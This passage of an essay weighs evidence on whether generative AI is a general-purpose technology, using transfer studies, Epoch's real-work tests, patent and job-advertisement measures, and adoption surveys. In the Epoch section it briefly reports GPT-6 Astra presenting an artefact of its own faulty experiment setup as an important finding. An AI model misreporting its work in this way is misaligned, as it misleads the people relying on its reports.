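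The kind of training matters too. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning on correct answers with reinforcement learning, in which the model practises for a score. In one task, the model had to combine four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other, the model followed a route through city streets, using compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. The table gives success rates under the changed rules, per game for the cards and per step for the route.

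| Task | Before this training | After fine-tuning on answers | After practice for a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Route | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

After fine-tuning on answers, the model had learned the old rules so firmly that it could hardly follow new ones, while practice improved its performance under both. The gain in the card game was small, though, and counting a king as 13 instead of 10 is a much smaller change than moving to a new field.

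*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, by Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), tested whether gains in mathematics carry over to more distant fields. It evaluated more than 20 models trained to reason, and most of those that had become good at mathematics failed to carry the gain into other fields. The team then trained one model on mathematics alone by both methods. Practice for a score usually preserved or improved the model's other abilities, while fine-tuning on answers often damaged them. Training in one field can therefore improve a model's abilities in others, but it doesn't always, and it can make them worse.

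Mechanize, a company that sells training environments, argued in 2025 that the experiments so far have been too small. Before GPT-3, developers usually fine-tuned a language model for each task, and much of that became unnecessary once training text was plentiful and varied enough. The company estimated that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 was trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person roughly six years of continuous work at five minutes each. It suggested that broad transfer might require about 10,000 years' worth, across many kinds of task. Mechanize would profit if developers believed this. But if the argument is right, each new field should need less training than the one before, and anyone with the training records could check that.

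### Broad competence below a usable standard

A model can know something about every field and still not be good enough to use in any of them without help. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (November 2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI at work, proposed calling the newest models "Jagged AGI". He used AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He thought Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 almost qualified, but found it still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

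The research group Epoch AI has measured such gaps on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, in October. Six models each attempted 11 tasks, ranging from graphic design to planning research projects. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

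In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Epoch marked AI models' work against the requirements it would set for its staff. Only work that met every requirement was fit to use. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, and did best at well-defined jobs such as coding and data analysis. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, then reported this as an important finding about the models. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 included so much information that readers would have struggled to find the point.

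*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent in the November round and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65. The two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so the index would not have predicted the gap. None of the six models reached the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached the contractor standard at analysing a data centre. The models also tended to rate their own output above better work by people, so asking a model to check itself would not have solved the problem.

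Simple arithmetic shows how an average of 82 per cent can go with no usable work at all. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each with a probability of 0.82, independently of the others. It meets all 20 in

0.82²⁰ ≈ 0.019,

or about 2 per cent of attempts. At 0.99 per requirement, it would succeed in about 82 per cent. Real mistakes tend to come in clusters, so these figures are only a guide. But they suggest that a model may look stuck for a long time and then become usable quite suddenly. That has already happened with one of Epoch's tasks. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart in one attempt, so Hong and colleagues dropped the task from the test, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

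Eleven tasks from one research group are weak evidence about other employers, many of whom would accept rougher work. But an employer with similar standards still needs staff to find and correct the faults in each piece. That labour is part of the cost of using the model in a new field, and a low price for the model does not reduce it.

### Fields that nobody prepared for

The most direct way to separate transfer from special training is to test a model on a task that no developer had a reason to prepare it for. Video games offer a partial example. Slay the Spire is almost ten years old, and people have written a great deal about how to win it. Its sequel came out in 2026, so models' training data contains less about it. Mantell and Stewart report that, at the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17 per cent of its runs in the old game and 35 per cent in the new one. The new game's hardest setting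 is easier: top human players win an estimated 95 per cent of their runs, compared with 85 per cent in the original. But Astra also did better relative to those players, winning over a third as often as they did in the sequel and a fifth as often in the original. Its skill evidently didn't come only from reading about the original. However, the two games are closely related, so the result is limited evidence of transfer to less similar tasks.

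The ARC-AGI-3 test was designed to go further. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the aim. MindStudio, a software company, notes that GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9 per cent depended on an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, while OpenAI's chart compared it with older models tested under less favourable conditions. The test's organisers called the result a step change in interactive reasoning, but cautioned that it did not prove general intelligence. Once such a test is well known, developers can also train models on similar games, and it gradually becomes another field they have prepared for.

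Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored 170 on Epoch's scale for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. If one general ability explained everything, the same model should lead in both fields. The differences are only a few points, and the uneven scores might come from the developer's choice of training data or from something else, so the result hints that special training matters but doesn't show how much.

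A better test would use a small trade that no developer is likely to serve, such as church organ repair. Experts could write the tasks privately and give the model the manuals an apprentice would have. They would then compare its results with those in a profitable field, such as accounting, on tasks that take a trained person equally long. If the model did about as well at organ repair, most of its accounting ability probably came from general skill. A large gap would suggest that much of that ability came from preparation for accounting in particular.

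Developers could learn even more from their own records. In the invented figures below, two developers each add ten fields of similar difficulty, one after another, and spend as much as they need to bring every field to a score of 90.

| Field added | Developer A: score before preparation | Developer A: cost to reach 90 | Developer B: score before preparation | Developer B: cost to reach 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
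| First | 40 | $10 million | 40 | $10 million |
| Fifth | 55 | $6 million | 40 | $10 million |
| Tenth | 70 | $3 million | 40 | $10 million |

Both developers end up with a model that scores 90 in all ten fields, so a customer who compared only the scores would think the models equally general. But adding another field will cost Developer A little, while Developer B will have to spend as much as it did on its first. The target for these comparisons should be work that an employer would accept, as in Epoch's test, because a model can score 90 on an exam long before anyone can use its work without checking it.

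## Testing AI against the definition with patents, job advertisements and task data

Only a developer can see whether each new field costs less to add than the last. Economists have therefore looked for signs of a general-purpose technology in data that outsiders can get, such as patents, job advertisements and lists of the tasks in each occupation. The signs are wide use, steady improvement, and innovation in the sectors that use the technology. All these measures are indirect, and electricity, the standard example of a general-purpose technology, did not qualify under one set of them.

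### Scoring a patent's generality

An American patent cites the earlier patents that limit what its owner can claim. If later patents in many fields cite an invention, it has probably been useful in all of them. Hall and Trajtenberg (2004), in *Uncovering GPTs with Patent Data*, used this idea to score individual patents. (In economists' titles, GPT stands for "general-purpose technology".) The score is

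*G* = 1 − Σ *s*ⱼ²,

where *s*ⱼ is the share of the citations that come from field *j*.

Suppose ten later patents cite a design for an electric motor: four for machine tools, three for pumps, two for vehicles and one for a record player. The shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Their squares add up to 0.30, and subtracting that from 1 gives the motor a score of 0.70. If all ten patents were for machine tools, it would score 0.

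Having few citations limits a patent's score. With two citations, the score can't exceed 0.5, even if they come from unrelated fields. Hall and Trajtenberg correct for this by multiplying the score by *N*/(*N* − 1), where *N* is the number of citations, which raises the motor's score to 0.78. But a patent with two citations can then score only 0 or 1, so the measure is still unreliable for recent or obscure patents.

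The score also depends on how the classification divides fields. The American system split chemistry into many classes that Hall and Trajtenberg regarded as essentially one, while some areas of physics had a single class. Ten citations spread evenly over five chemical classes would score 0.80, and ten from one physics class would score 0, even if the inventions were equally varied. This may partly explain why chemical patents scored as the most general, although the international classification gave a similar result.

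Hall and Trajtenberg also measured how fast patenting grew in each class and how long citations took to arrive, and these measures pointed to different technologies. From 780 very highly cited patents, they picked twenty that combined high generality with fast growth and with citations from patents that were themselves general. Eighteen of the twenty concerned information and communication technology, mostly software and internet commerce, which is plausible for the 1980s and 1990s. But one of the other two covered absorbable surgical stitches, so a patent can pass all these tests without belonging to a general-purpose technology.

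### The test that electricity failed

Moser and Nicholas (2004), in *Was electricity a general purpose technology?*, applied similar measures to electricity. According to Petralia (2017), in *Unravelling the Trail of a GPT*, they used patents held by publicly traded companies in the 1920s and rejected the idea that electricity was general-purpose. Petralia notes that a later patent study found that a gene-splicing method did have the characteristics of a general-purpose technology. If patent tests classify gene splicing as general-purpose but not electricity, either the tests or the concept is flawed.

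The timing of the citations probably explains much of the result. Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022) point out in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?* that Moser and Nicholas counted citations made between 1976 and 2002. That is more than 45 years after the inventions. The basic electric motor was already decades old in the 1920s, and by 1976 a washing machine designer had no reason to cite anyone for using one, because citations are meant to mark out what is new in an invention, not to list everything it depends on. An industry's patents therefore become less likely to cite a technology as the industry absorbs it more completely.

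Petralia instead used measures from the period itself: how fast electrical patenting grew, how many other types of patent mentioned electrical technology, and how often a single patent combined it with something else. Electricity qualifies as a general-purpose technology on these measures. Electrical and electronic inventions rose from about 1 per cent of American patents in 1850 to nearly 10 per cent in 1930.

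However, Petralia was sure before he began that electricity was a general-purpose technology. He argued that if patent data could not identify it as one, economists should doubt the data or the criteria. It is reasonable to check a measure against a known case, but economists agree on only a few general-purpose technologies, and with so few cases it is easy to adjust a measure until all of them pass. A good test would also have to reject technologies that are widely used but not general-purpose, such as the felt-tipped pen.

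Productivity tests also give conflicting results for electricity. *In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* (2007) argued that patents are the wrong tool for studying productivity. It found that electrification clearly raised energy productivity in Swedish industries that used electricity for several purposes. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* compared factories in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and found that the gains varied too much between countries to count as a general boost. Even with a century of hindsight, electricity passes some tests and fails others, so one failed test would be weak evidence that AI is not a general-purpose technology.

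### Patents on generative AI

In June 2025, OECD economists Calvino, Haerle and Liu applied the same criteria to generative AI in *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* They found patents in more than twenty areas of use between 2000 and 2023. PPC Land's *Generative AI shows characteristics of general purpose technology* gives the numbers for four of these areas.

| Area | Generative AI patents, 2000–2023 |
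|---|---|
| Software | 32,780 |
| Life and medical sciences | 5,994 |
| Business solutions | 5,473 |
| Banking and finance | 1,420 |

Software has more than five times as many patents as the next area, but this lead is hard to interpret. Nearly all AI is software, so the category may include inventions that improve the core technology as well as uses of it. Treating these four counts as citations, for illustration, gives a generality score of 0.45. Excluding software raises it to 0.59, close to the maximum of 0.67 for three areas. So whether generative AI looks concentrated or widespread depends largely on whether software counts as a user of AI.

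Patent counts also reflect legal strategy. Hall and Trajtenberg noted that some semiconductor firms built large collections of patents after the mid-1980s to protect themselves from lawsuits and bargain with competitors. If AI companies do the same, the number of patents will grow faster than the number of useful inventions.

The OECD economists also found that more than 80 per cent of generative AI patents from 2010 to 2020 received at least one citation within three years, and that citations to those published in 2018 came from 34 fields, including transport and medical technology. The number of fields is a crude measure because a field with one citation counts as much as a field with a thousand. The patents also predate ChatGPT, so they provide little direct evidence of what people have built on current models.

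A better test of complementarity is a chain of citations that leads back to generative AI. For example, a patent on a medical scanner might cite a patent on image generation, and a later image-generation patent might cite the scanner patent. This is close to the two-way link in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model. Calvino and colleagues found that such chains became more common between 2010 and 2022, but their number would also tend to rise simply because there were more patents to link.

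None of these measures can distinguish a general-purpose technology from many narrow products that use the same method. For example, developers of software for medical scans traditionally needed years of new work for each disease, but their patents would still make AI look widespread in medicine because patents don't record how much work each adaptation took.

### Job advertisements

Patents also take about three years on average to go from application to grant, and they record invention but not adoption. Goldfarb and colleagues therefore turned to job advertisements, since a company that plans to use a new technology usually has to hire people who understand it. Their data, from Burning Glass Technologies, covered about 202 million American advertisements posted online between January 2010 and October 2019. They compared 21 technologies that appeared both on a well-known annual list of hyped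 inventions and among the skills Burning Glass recorded.

They measured how evenly each technology's advertisements were spread across industries with the Gini coefficient, which economists normally use for income inequality. A technology with 25 advertisements in each of four industries scores 0, while one with 97 in a single industry and one in each of the others scores 0.72. A low score means wide use. They calculated the score for all advertisements, then for research jobs alone as a sign of innovation in the industries that use the technology. They treated the number and share of research jobs as signs that the technology was still improving.

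| Measure, 2019 | Machine learning | Other technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread across industries, all jobs | Near the top | Telecommunications and robotics led, followed by cloud computing |
| Number of research jobs | First | Cloud computing, robotics and telecommunications came next |
| Research jobs as a share of the total | Over 10% | Those three were all below 10% |
| Even spread across industries, research jobs | First | Cloud computing, robotics, telecommunications and the internet of things also did well |

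Machine learning was the only technology near the top on every measure. Goldfarb and colleagues concluded that machine learning, together with closely related skills such as data science, was relatively likely to be a general-purpose technology. Employers hardly separated these skills. For example, 54 per cent of job advertisements that mentioned natural language processing also mentioned machine learning.

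The results rank the 21 technologies but set no score above which one counts as general-purpose, so one would have come first even if none of them were. Goldfarb and colleagues checked their method against patent measures based on Petralia's. The two were strongly correlated, and the job advertisements helped predict patents five years later, even after allowing for earlier patents. Job advertisements are therefore a useful early indicator of later patent measures, but it is uncertain how well either reflects generality.

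Research jobs are also an imperfect sign that a technology is improving. As Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge, many researchers use microscopes without improving them. They defined research jobs by skills in research methods and in laboratory, medical and clinical research, so they probably missed many software engineers who were improving machine learning. If so, machine learning ranked first in the number of research jobs even though its jobs were undercounted.

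The latest comparable figures come from Lightcast, formerly Burning Glass. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026), by Baily, Byrne and colleagues, reports that 31 per cent of job advertisements in the information sector mentioned AI or related skills in May 2026, up from 10 per cent in 2021. The average across all sectors was 7 per cent. Demand is growing fast but is still concentrated. The figures lack the separate count of research jobs that made the earlier study informative, and they may count a request for someone who can use a chatbot the same as one for someone who can build a model.

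Such figures can also fall when a technology succeeds. Few employers now ask for experience with electricity, although nearly all of them use it. Goldfarb and colleagues accept that their method can't detect technologies that have already spread widely and no longer lead to much new research. If using a language model becomes as ordinary as using email, the share of advertisements that mention AI could drop while use keeps rising.

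### Tasks that AI could speed up

Economists can make a forecast even earlier by asking which tasks a technology could help with. Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors did this for language models, using a US government database that breaks occupations into tasks. They counted a task as directly exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it took without reducing quality. Another category covered tasks that needed extra software built around the model to meet this standard.

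According to PPC Land's summary, "GPTs are GPTs" estimates that large language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80 per cent of American workers, and at least half the tasks of 19 per cent. These estimates are based on judgements about written task descriptions, not on measurements of anyone's work.

Exposure measures also depend heavily on how they weight tasks that need extra software. Suppose an office job has ten tasks, and a language model could halve the time for two of them on its own and for another four with extra software. The job is 20 per cent exposed if those four tasks get no weight, 40 per cent if they get half weight, and 60 per cent if they get full weight. Only full weight would place it among the jobs with at least half their tasks exposed. Baily and colleagues cite a warning by Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) that exposure measures are highly sensitive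 to such assumptions.

High exposure is evidence of only one of the three properties, wide use. The light bulb would have scored well on a similar measure in 1880, although its boost to growth was temporary. An exposure score can't show whether a technology will lead people to invent new products and ways of working.

### Tasks that people bring to AI

Records of actual use avoid some of the guesswork. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied 200,000 American conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a free chatbot, from January to September 2024. A language model matched each conversation to a list of 332 work activities, recording the user's goal separately from what the AI did. If someone asks for help fixing a printer, for example, the user's goal is to repair equipment, while the AI is explaining or teaching.

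The researchers then gave each occupation an applicability score, counting only activities that made up at least 0.05 per cent of use. For each activity, they multiplied its importance to the occupation by how often the AI completed the user's task and by how often the AI could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. They added these products to get the occupation's score.

Suppose writing letters makes up half of a clerk's job. If the AI completes 80 per cent of such requests and can handle at least a moderate part of the work in 50 per cent of them, letter-writing adds 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.20 to the clerk's score. It counts only if it makes up at least 0.05 per cent of all use; at 0.04 per cent, it would add nothing. Tomlinson and colleagues found that moving this threshold hardly changed the order of occupations but changed their scores a lot. The scores are therefore more reliable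 for comparing how applicable AI is to different jobs than for estimating what percentage of a job it can do.

People used Copilot mostly to find, write and explain information. Most occupations involve some of this work, so AI was applicable to at least part of most of them. Use also became more varied over nine months. In the first month, 20 kinds of goal made up three-quarters of activity, and in the last month 28 did. This increase is better evidence of a spreading technology than a high score at any one time.

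The scores had a correlation of 0.73 with those of Eloundou and her co-authors, so judgements made before most of this use predicted it fairly well, though they underestimated how useful AI would be to proofreaders and software developers. Some of this agreement was to be expected, because both studies used the same kind of task data and desk work was always likely to score higher than physical work.

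Potential use and actual use can differ in either direction. An insurer's claims department may be highly exposed to AI but hardly use it because its records are disorganized or checking the answers takes too long. People may also use a chatbot for tasks where it saves them little time. Someone who asks about a job's tasks may not do that job. The Copilot conversations were anonymous, so a tenant who asked about a lease could have raised the score for lawyers. The data also predate current models, which can do much longer tasks.

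### The favourable verdicts

Calvino and colleagues concluded that generative AI has "considerable potential to qualify" as a general-purpose technology and that it already appears to have all three properties. They expect the largest gains to come from the innovations it leads to in other fields, and warn that these may take time.

Their evidence of improvement includes the computing used to train models, which grew 4.4-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024. This growth alone doesn't show that AI has become more efficient, just as burning more coal to get more power doesn't make a steam engine more efficient. Baily and colleagues make this distinction and look for improvement at a given cost. The cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024. A $349 graphics chip performed 0.3 trillion calculations a second in 2007, and a $299 one performed 15.1 trillion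 in 2024, so the price per unit of computing speed fell nearly sixtyfold in 17 years. Steady improvement is the best supported of the three properties.

Their evidence for innovation in other sectors is less convincing. They list ChatGPT itself, assistants for programmers, tools that connect AI to robots, and agents that handle medical paperwork. Many of these are ways of delivering AI to users, and AI or software companies made most of them. They are like better switches and wiring for electricity, while the kind of innovation that makes a technology general-purpose is a factory changing its layout because it no longer needs shafts. Baily and Kane's case studies of health care, finance, information and electricity found companies experimenting with generative AI in all four sectors, with some disappointing results.

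Baily and colleagues also think that generative AI is an invention of a method of invention, because it can help researchers observe, analyse, communicate and organise their work. The OECD economists see signs of this in drug discovery and in generating research ideas. The most convincing measurement of this effect is Hill and Stein's finding that research on proteins increased after AlphaFold's predictions appeared. But AlphaFold is a specialised system, so its success doesn't show how much a general language model speeds up research in other fields.

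Baily and colleagues called the evidence for both conclusions "substantial" in July 2025, but "suggestive" in the version they published in 2026. The milder word may only reflect editing, but it fits the evidence better because the data on innovation by users are still limited.

### Objections from before current models

Bresnahan, one of the two economists who defined general-purpose technologies, was more cautious about AI. In *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?* (2024), he argued that AI's early commercial uses were narrow but extremely profitable, and that AI would need further innovations to become general-purpose. Those early uses succeeded where companies did not first have to reorganise their work around digital data, a change called digital transformation, which all the uses that would spread AI through the economy require.

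Part of this argument is out of date because the article mainly concerns the machine learning of the 2010s, when a company typically trained a separate model for each job. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj explain in *Old Moats for New Models* that foundation models can do many different tasks with little extra training. This is one of the innovations that AI needed, and it means that technical limits no longer confine a profitable use to one industry.

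The part about digital transformation has held up much better. Azoulay and colleagues apply it to generative AI and argue that the obstacles in farming, construction and finance may come less from technology than from incentives and the cost of changing an organisation. A model that reads contracts perfectly is of little use to a builder whose contracts exist only on paper. AI might eventually do much of the digitising, which would weaken even this part of the argument, but someone would still have to decide how the work should change.

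Azoulay and colleagues add that if a few companies control the foundation models and the computing and data behind them, other firms may have less reason to invent things that depend on those models. This resembles the pricing problem in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model. A technically general system could then spread more slowly than its abilities would allow.

Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, argue that AI is better understood as a large technical system than as a general-purpose technology. A large technical system is a network of interdependent equipment, organisations and rules, like the telephone network. An AI system needs an algorithm, computing power, data and a defined environment to work in, and different industries supply them. They accept that AI is improving and leads to innovation elsewhere. But they think the general-purpose label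 describes a single technology that many industries adopt, and that AI is becoming something more like infrastructure.

They wrote before current models, and took as a premise that each neural network is tied to the task it performs, with only rare and partial exceptions. This was a fair description of AlphaZero or a pneumonia detector, but not of a language model that can draft a contract and help to design a protein.

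Their point about infrastructure doesn't depend on that premise, and the growth of AI has made it stronger. Current models need enormous amounts of computing, so a shortage of chips or electricity can hold back every industry that uses the models. But a technology can be both a large technical system and a general-purpose technology. Electricity supply is a classic example of a large technical system, and Bekar and colleagues count electricity as a general-purpose technology. Vannuccini and Prytkova's argument is therefore more useful as a guide to where AI's spread might stall than as a reason to reject the general-purpose label.

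### How early each test works

| Test | Earliest useful result | Main ways it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Task exposure | Before anyone uses the technology | Assumptions about future software |
| Records of use | Within months of release | Unrepresentative users, arbitrary thresholds |
| Job advertisements | When employers start hiring for it | Fashion, and skills too new or too ordinary to mention |
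| Patent growth and combinations | A few years after the inventions | Legal strategy, and the choice of which patents count as AI |
| Generality of citations | About ten years after the patents | Field boundaries, and users who no longer cite the technology |
| National productivity | Often decades | Other causes of growth |

The tests that work early mostly measure how widely people could use a technology or have begun to use it. It takes longer to show whether the technology leads to innovation in other industries, because those industries have to invent something first. Job advertisements for researchers are the best early substitute, since companies have to hire researchers before they have anything to patent.

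A fast measure is of little help if the technology isn't ready. When Goldfarb and colleagues applied their measures to 2010, machine learning did not look like a general-purpose technology, because few industries were advertising jobs in it. Its commercial promise became clear only in 2012, when a method called deep learning did unusually well in an image-recognition contest. By 2019, machine learning was near the top on every measure. Quantum computing was among the least widespread of the 21 technologies that year, but this is as weak evidence about its future as the 2010 result was about machine learning's.

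## How fast generative AI is spreading, and what that shows

Baily and colleagues report that, early in 2026, estimates of the share of businesses using AI ranged from the US Census Bureau's 17 per cent to the consultancy McKinsey's 88 per cent. They also cite a Gallup poll that found 50 per cent of American workers had used AI at work but only 13 per cent did so daily. These figures can all be right, because the three organisations surveyed different groups and asked different questions.

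The spread of a technology can be divided into four stages. In the first, which can take an afternoon, someone tries a tool. At an insurer, for example, one claims handler might ask a chatbot to reword an awkward letter. A few months later, most of the handlers use it every week, which is the second stage, regular use. In the third, AI becomes part of a process, as when the insurer connects a model to its claims system so that every new claim passes through it. In the fourth, the business reorganises. The insurer might merge its claims and sales offices and offer a policy that pays small claims within minutes, which it could not have sold before. Most of the gains that economists expect from a general-purpose technology come from the last two stages, which require co-invention.

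### Why the surveys disagree

The Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of American businesses, most of which are small. McKinsey uses a convenience sample, and in 2026 more than a third of its respondents worked for organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion. In that survey, 89 per cent of respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, according to *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026).

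Large firms are more likely to use AI, so the share of firms using it is lower than the share of workers those firms employ. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18 per cent of firms used AI around the turn of the year, and that they employed 32 per cent of workers. In an extreme case where nine shops have ten employees each, a chain has 910, and only the chain uses AI, 10 per cent of firms use AI but 91 per cent of workers are employed by a firm that does. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts the Bureau's figures by firm size. By early October, about 41 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21 to 24 per cent of those with fewer than 50.

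That still leaves a gap of almost 50 points between the Census Bureau's largest size group and McKinsey's respondents. This is partly because a firm with 250 employees is much smaller than a billion-dollar corporation, and because the Bureau asks only about the previous two weeks. The Census working paper found rates of 50 to 60 per cent among very large firms in information, professional services and finance. Managers who answer a survey about AI are probably also keener on it than most.

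The wording of the question has a large effect too. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services". The think tank EIG points out that this leaves out uses such as marketing and accounting. In September 2025, 10 per cent of firms said yes. Two months later the Bureau asked about "any of its business functions", and 17 per cent said yes. Under the old question, AI use among large firms seemed to fall in the summer of 2025. Under the new one, it rose by about ten percentage points between February and October 2026. Since mid-October 2026 the Bureau's form has used the term "Super Intelligence", which a presidential order introduced, with a note that this used to be called AI.

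Gallup counts people, and its 50 per cent includes anyone who uses AI at work a few times a year. Some of them use it even though their employer has not adopted it. The Census working paper found that employees used AI for their tasks in 23 per cent of firms, while 18 per cent of firms used it in a business function.

These figures have since risen. Baily and colleagues date the 17 per cent to March 2026, but the Census results in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* show 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025, about 19 per cent in March and 24.6 per cent in early October. (The first two results with the new term were 24.2 and 25.0 per cent.) If the share keeps growing by about eight points a year, it will pass 50 per cent in late 2029. Firms' forecasts were slightly low. Between December and May, 20 to 23 per cent of firms expected to be using AI within six months, according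 to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

Gallup's 50 and 13 per cent come from a February 2026 survey, which Kemp describes in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*. By August, the figures had risen to 53 and 16 per cent, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of the businesses in payment records from the finance company Ramp paid for an AI product in September. But Ramp's customers are not representative of American businesses, and the figure includes businesses that pay for AI even if nobody there uses it.

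The table places the newest figures in the four stages.

| Stage | Share | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying a tool | 53% | US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | Gallup, August 2026 |
| Trying a tool | Over half | Businesses in Ramp's records that paid for AI that month | FRED Blog, September 2026 |
| Regular use | 32% | US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a week | Gallup, August 2026 |
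| Regular use | 25% | US firms that used AI in the previous two weeks | Kent Applied, November 2026 |
| Regular use | 89% | Respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | Tinkoff and colleagues, mid-2026 |
| Built into a process | 44% | Respondents at organisations using AI who say it is scaling across the business | Tinkoff and colleagues, mid-2026 |
| Reorganised business | 14% | Employees at organisations with AI who strongly agree that it has transformed how work gets done | Gallup, May 2026 |

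The last two rows are the least certain, because "scaling" and "transformed" mean different things to different people. The final figure, 14 per cent, covers only employees whose organisation has AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 47 per cent of employees said their organisation had integrated AI tools, as Kemp reports in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, so the 14 per cent is about 7 per cent of all employees.

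### Records of what organisations do with ChatGPT

Surveys depend on memory and on how people understand the question. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by using OpenAI's records of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that organisations buy for their staff. All five researchers work for OpenAI, two as paid contractors.

The amount of text that ChatGPT Enterprise generated grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organisations that already had it in June 2025, the amount grew about fourfold. These older customers therefore added about three times the starting amount, out of a total increase of six times, so about half of the growth came from deeper use. Growth also sped up among older and newer customers at the same time, early in 2026. A change that affected all of them, such as better models, is a more likely explanation than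 each organisation learning at its own pace, since in that case the first to join should have sped up first. More text doesn't necessarily mean more work, though, because newer models may give longer answers.

Use of ChatGPT was broad within organisations. At the average organisation, engineers and other technical staff made up only about 11 per cent of weekly users after six months, and executives made up 9 per cent. In a given week, more than half of users wrote documents with it, nearly half did technical computer work, and many did research, planning or legal tasks. The records are good evidence of regular use across many kinds of office work, but much weaker evidence on whether organisations had built ChatGPT into a process. Trainees and other early-career staff sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm, which looks more like individuals asking for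 help than departments reorganising their work.

Listed American companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise tended to be larger than the rest, with a median of 2,934 employees against 424. Companies were also more likely to buy it if they had spent heavily per employee on administration, sales and research in earlier years. Chatterji and colleagues take this as a sign that AI, like earlier general-purpose technologies, depends on skills and organisation that a firm already has. This is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect if co-invention were the hard part.

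### Dating the start of generative AI

Whether AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies depends on when the count begins. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes a technology's breakthrough, first usable product and mass standard. It compares AI with electricity, personal computers and the internet by counting from the first usable product of each. For generative AI, it chooses GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in February 2019. The other two possible dates are November 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet made deep learning famous, and November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared.

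The table gives the years each technology took to reach roughly half of its potential use at work. (Esposito and Zhang have no breakthrough date for the internet, so the table uses 1969, when its predecessor ARPANET connected its first computers.)

| Level reached | From the breakthrough | From the first usable product | From the mass standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity: 53% of factory power in 1919 | 37 (first power stations) | 23 (power from Niagara, 1896) | – |
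| Computers: 46% of workers in 1993 | 22 (microprocessor) | 16 (first mass-market PCs) | 12 (IBM PC) |
| Internet: 42% of workers in 2001 | 32 (ARPANET) | 6 (commercial opening, 1995) | – |
| Generative AI: 45% of workers in mid-2026 | 13½ (AlexNet) | 7 (GPT-2) | 3½ (ChatGPT) |

AI has spread faster than personal computers in every column. Its lead over the internet is much less certain because it depends on the start date. AI took slightly longer than the internet did from its commercial opening if we count from GPT-2, but little more than half as long if we count from ChatGPT. Neither date is ideal, because GPT-2 could write passable paragraphs but was of almost no use in an office, and OpenAI had already been selling access to language models for two years when ChatGPT appeared. Counting from those first sales in 2020, AI took six years, the same as the internet.

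A worse problem with the comparison to electricity is that the percentages measure different things. Electricity's figure is the share of all factory power that motors supplied, while AI's counts a worker who uses it for ten minutes the same as one who uses it all day. The closest equivalent for AI would be its share of work. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, who used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, or about 4 per cent of a 40-hour week. Motors supplied 5 per cent of American factory power in 1899 and 10 per cent eight years after Niagara, so by this measure AI seems to be spreading no faster than electricity did. However, executives may be light users, and time is an increasingly poor measure now that an AI agent can work for hours on a request that took a minute to type.

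### Effects on firms and workers

People are far more likely to report gains from AI for themselves than for their organisations. In McKinsey's survey, 80 per cent of respondents who used AI said it had made them more productive, but only 37 per cent of respondents said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit. The share reporting added profit hardly changed in a year, even though more organisations were scaling up their use of AI. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, nine in ten executives said AI had had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

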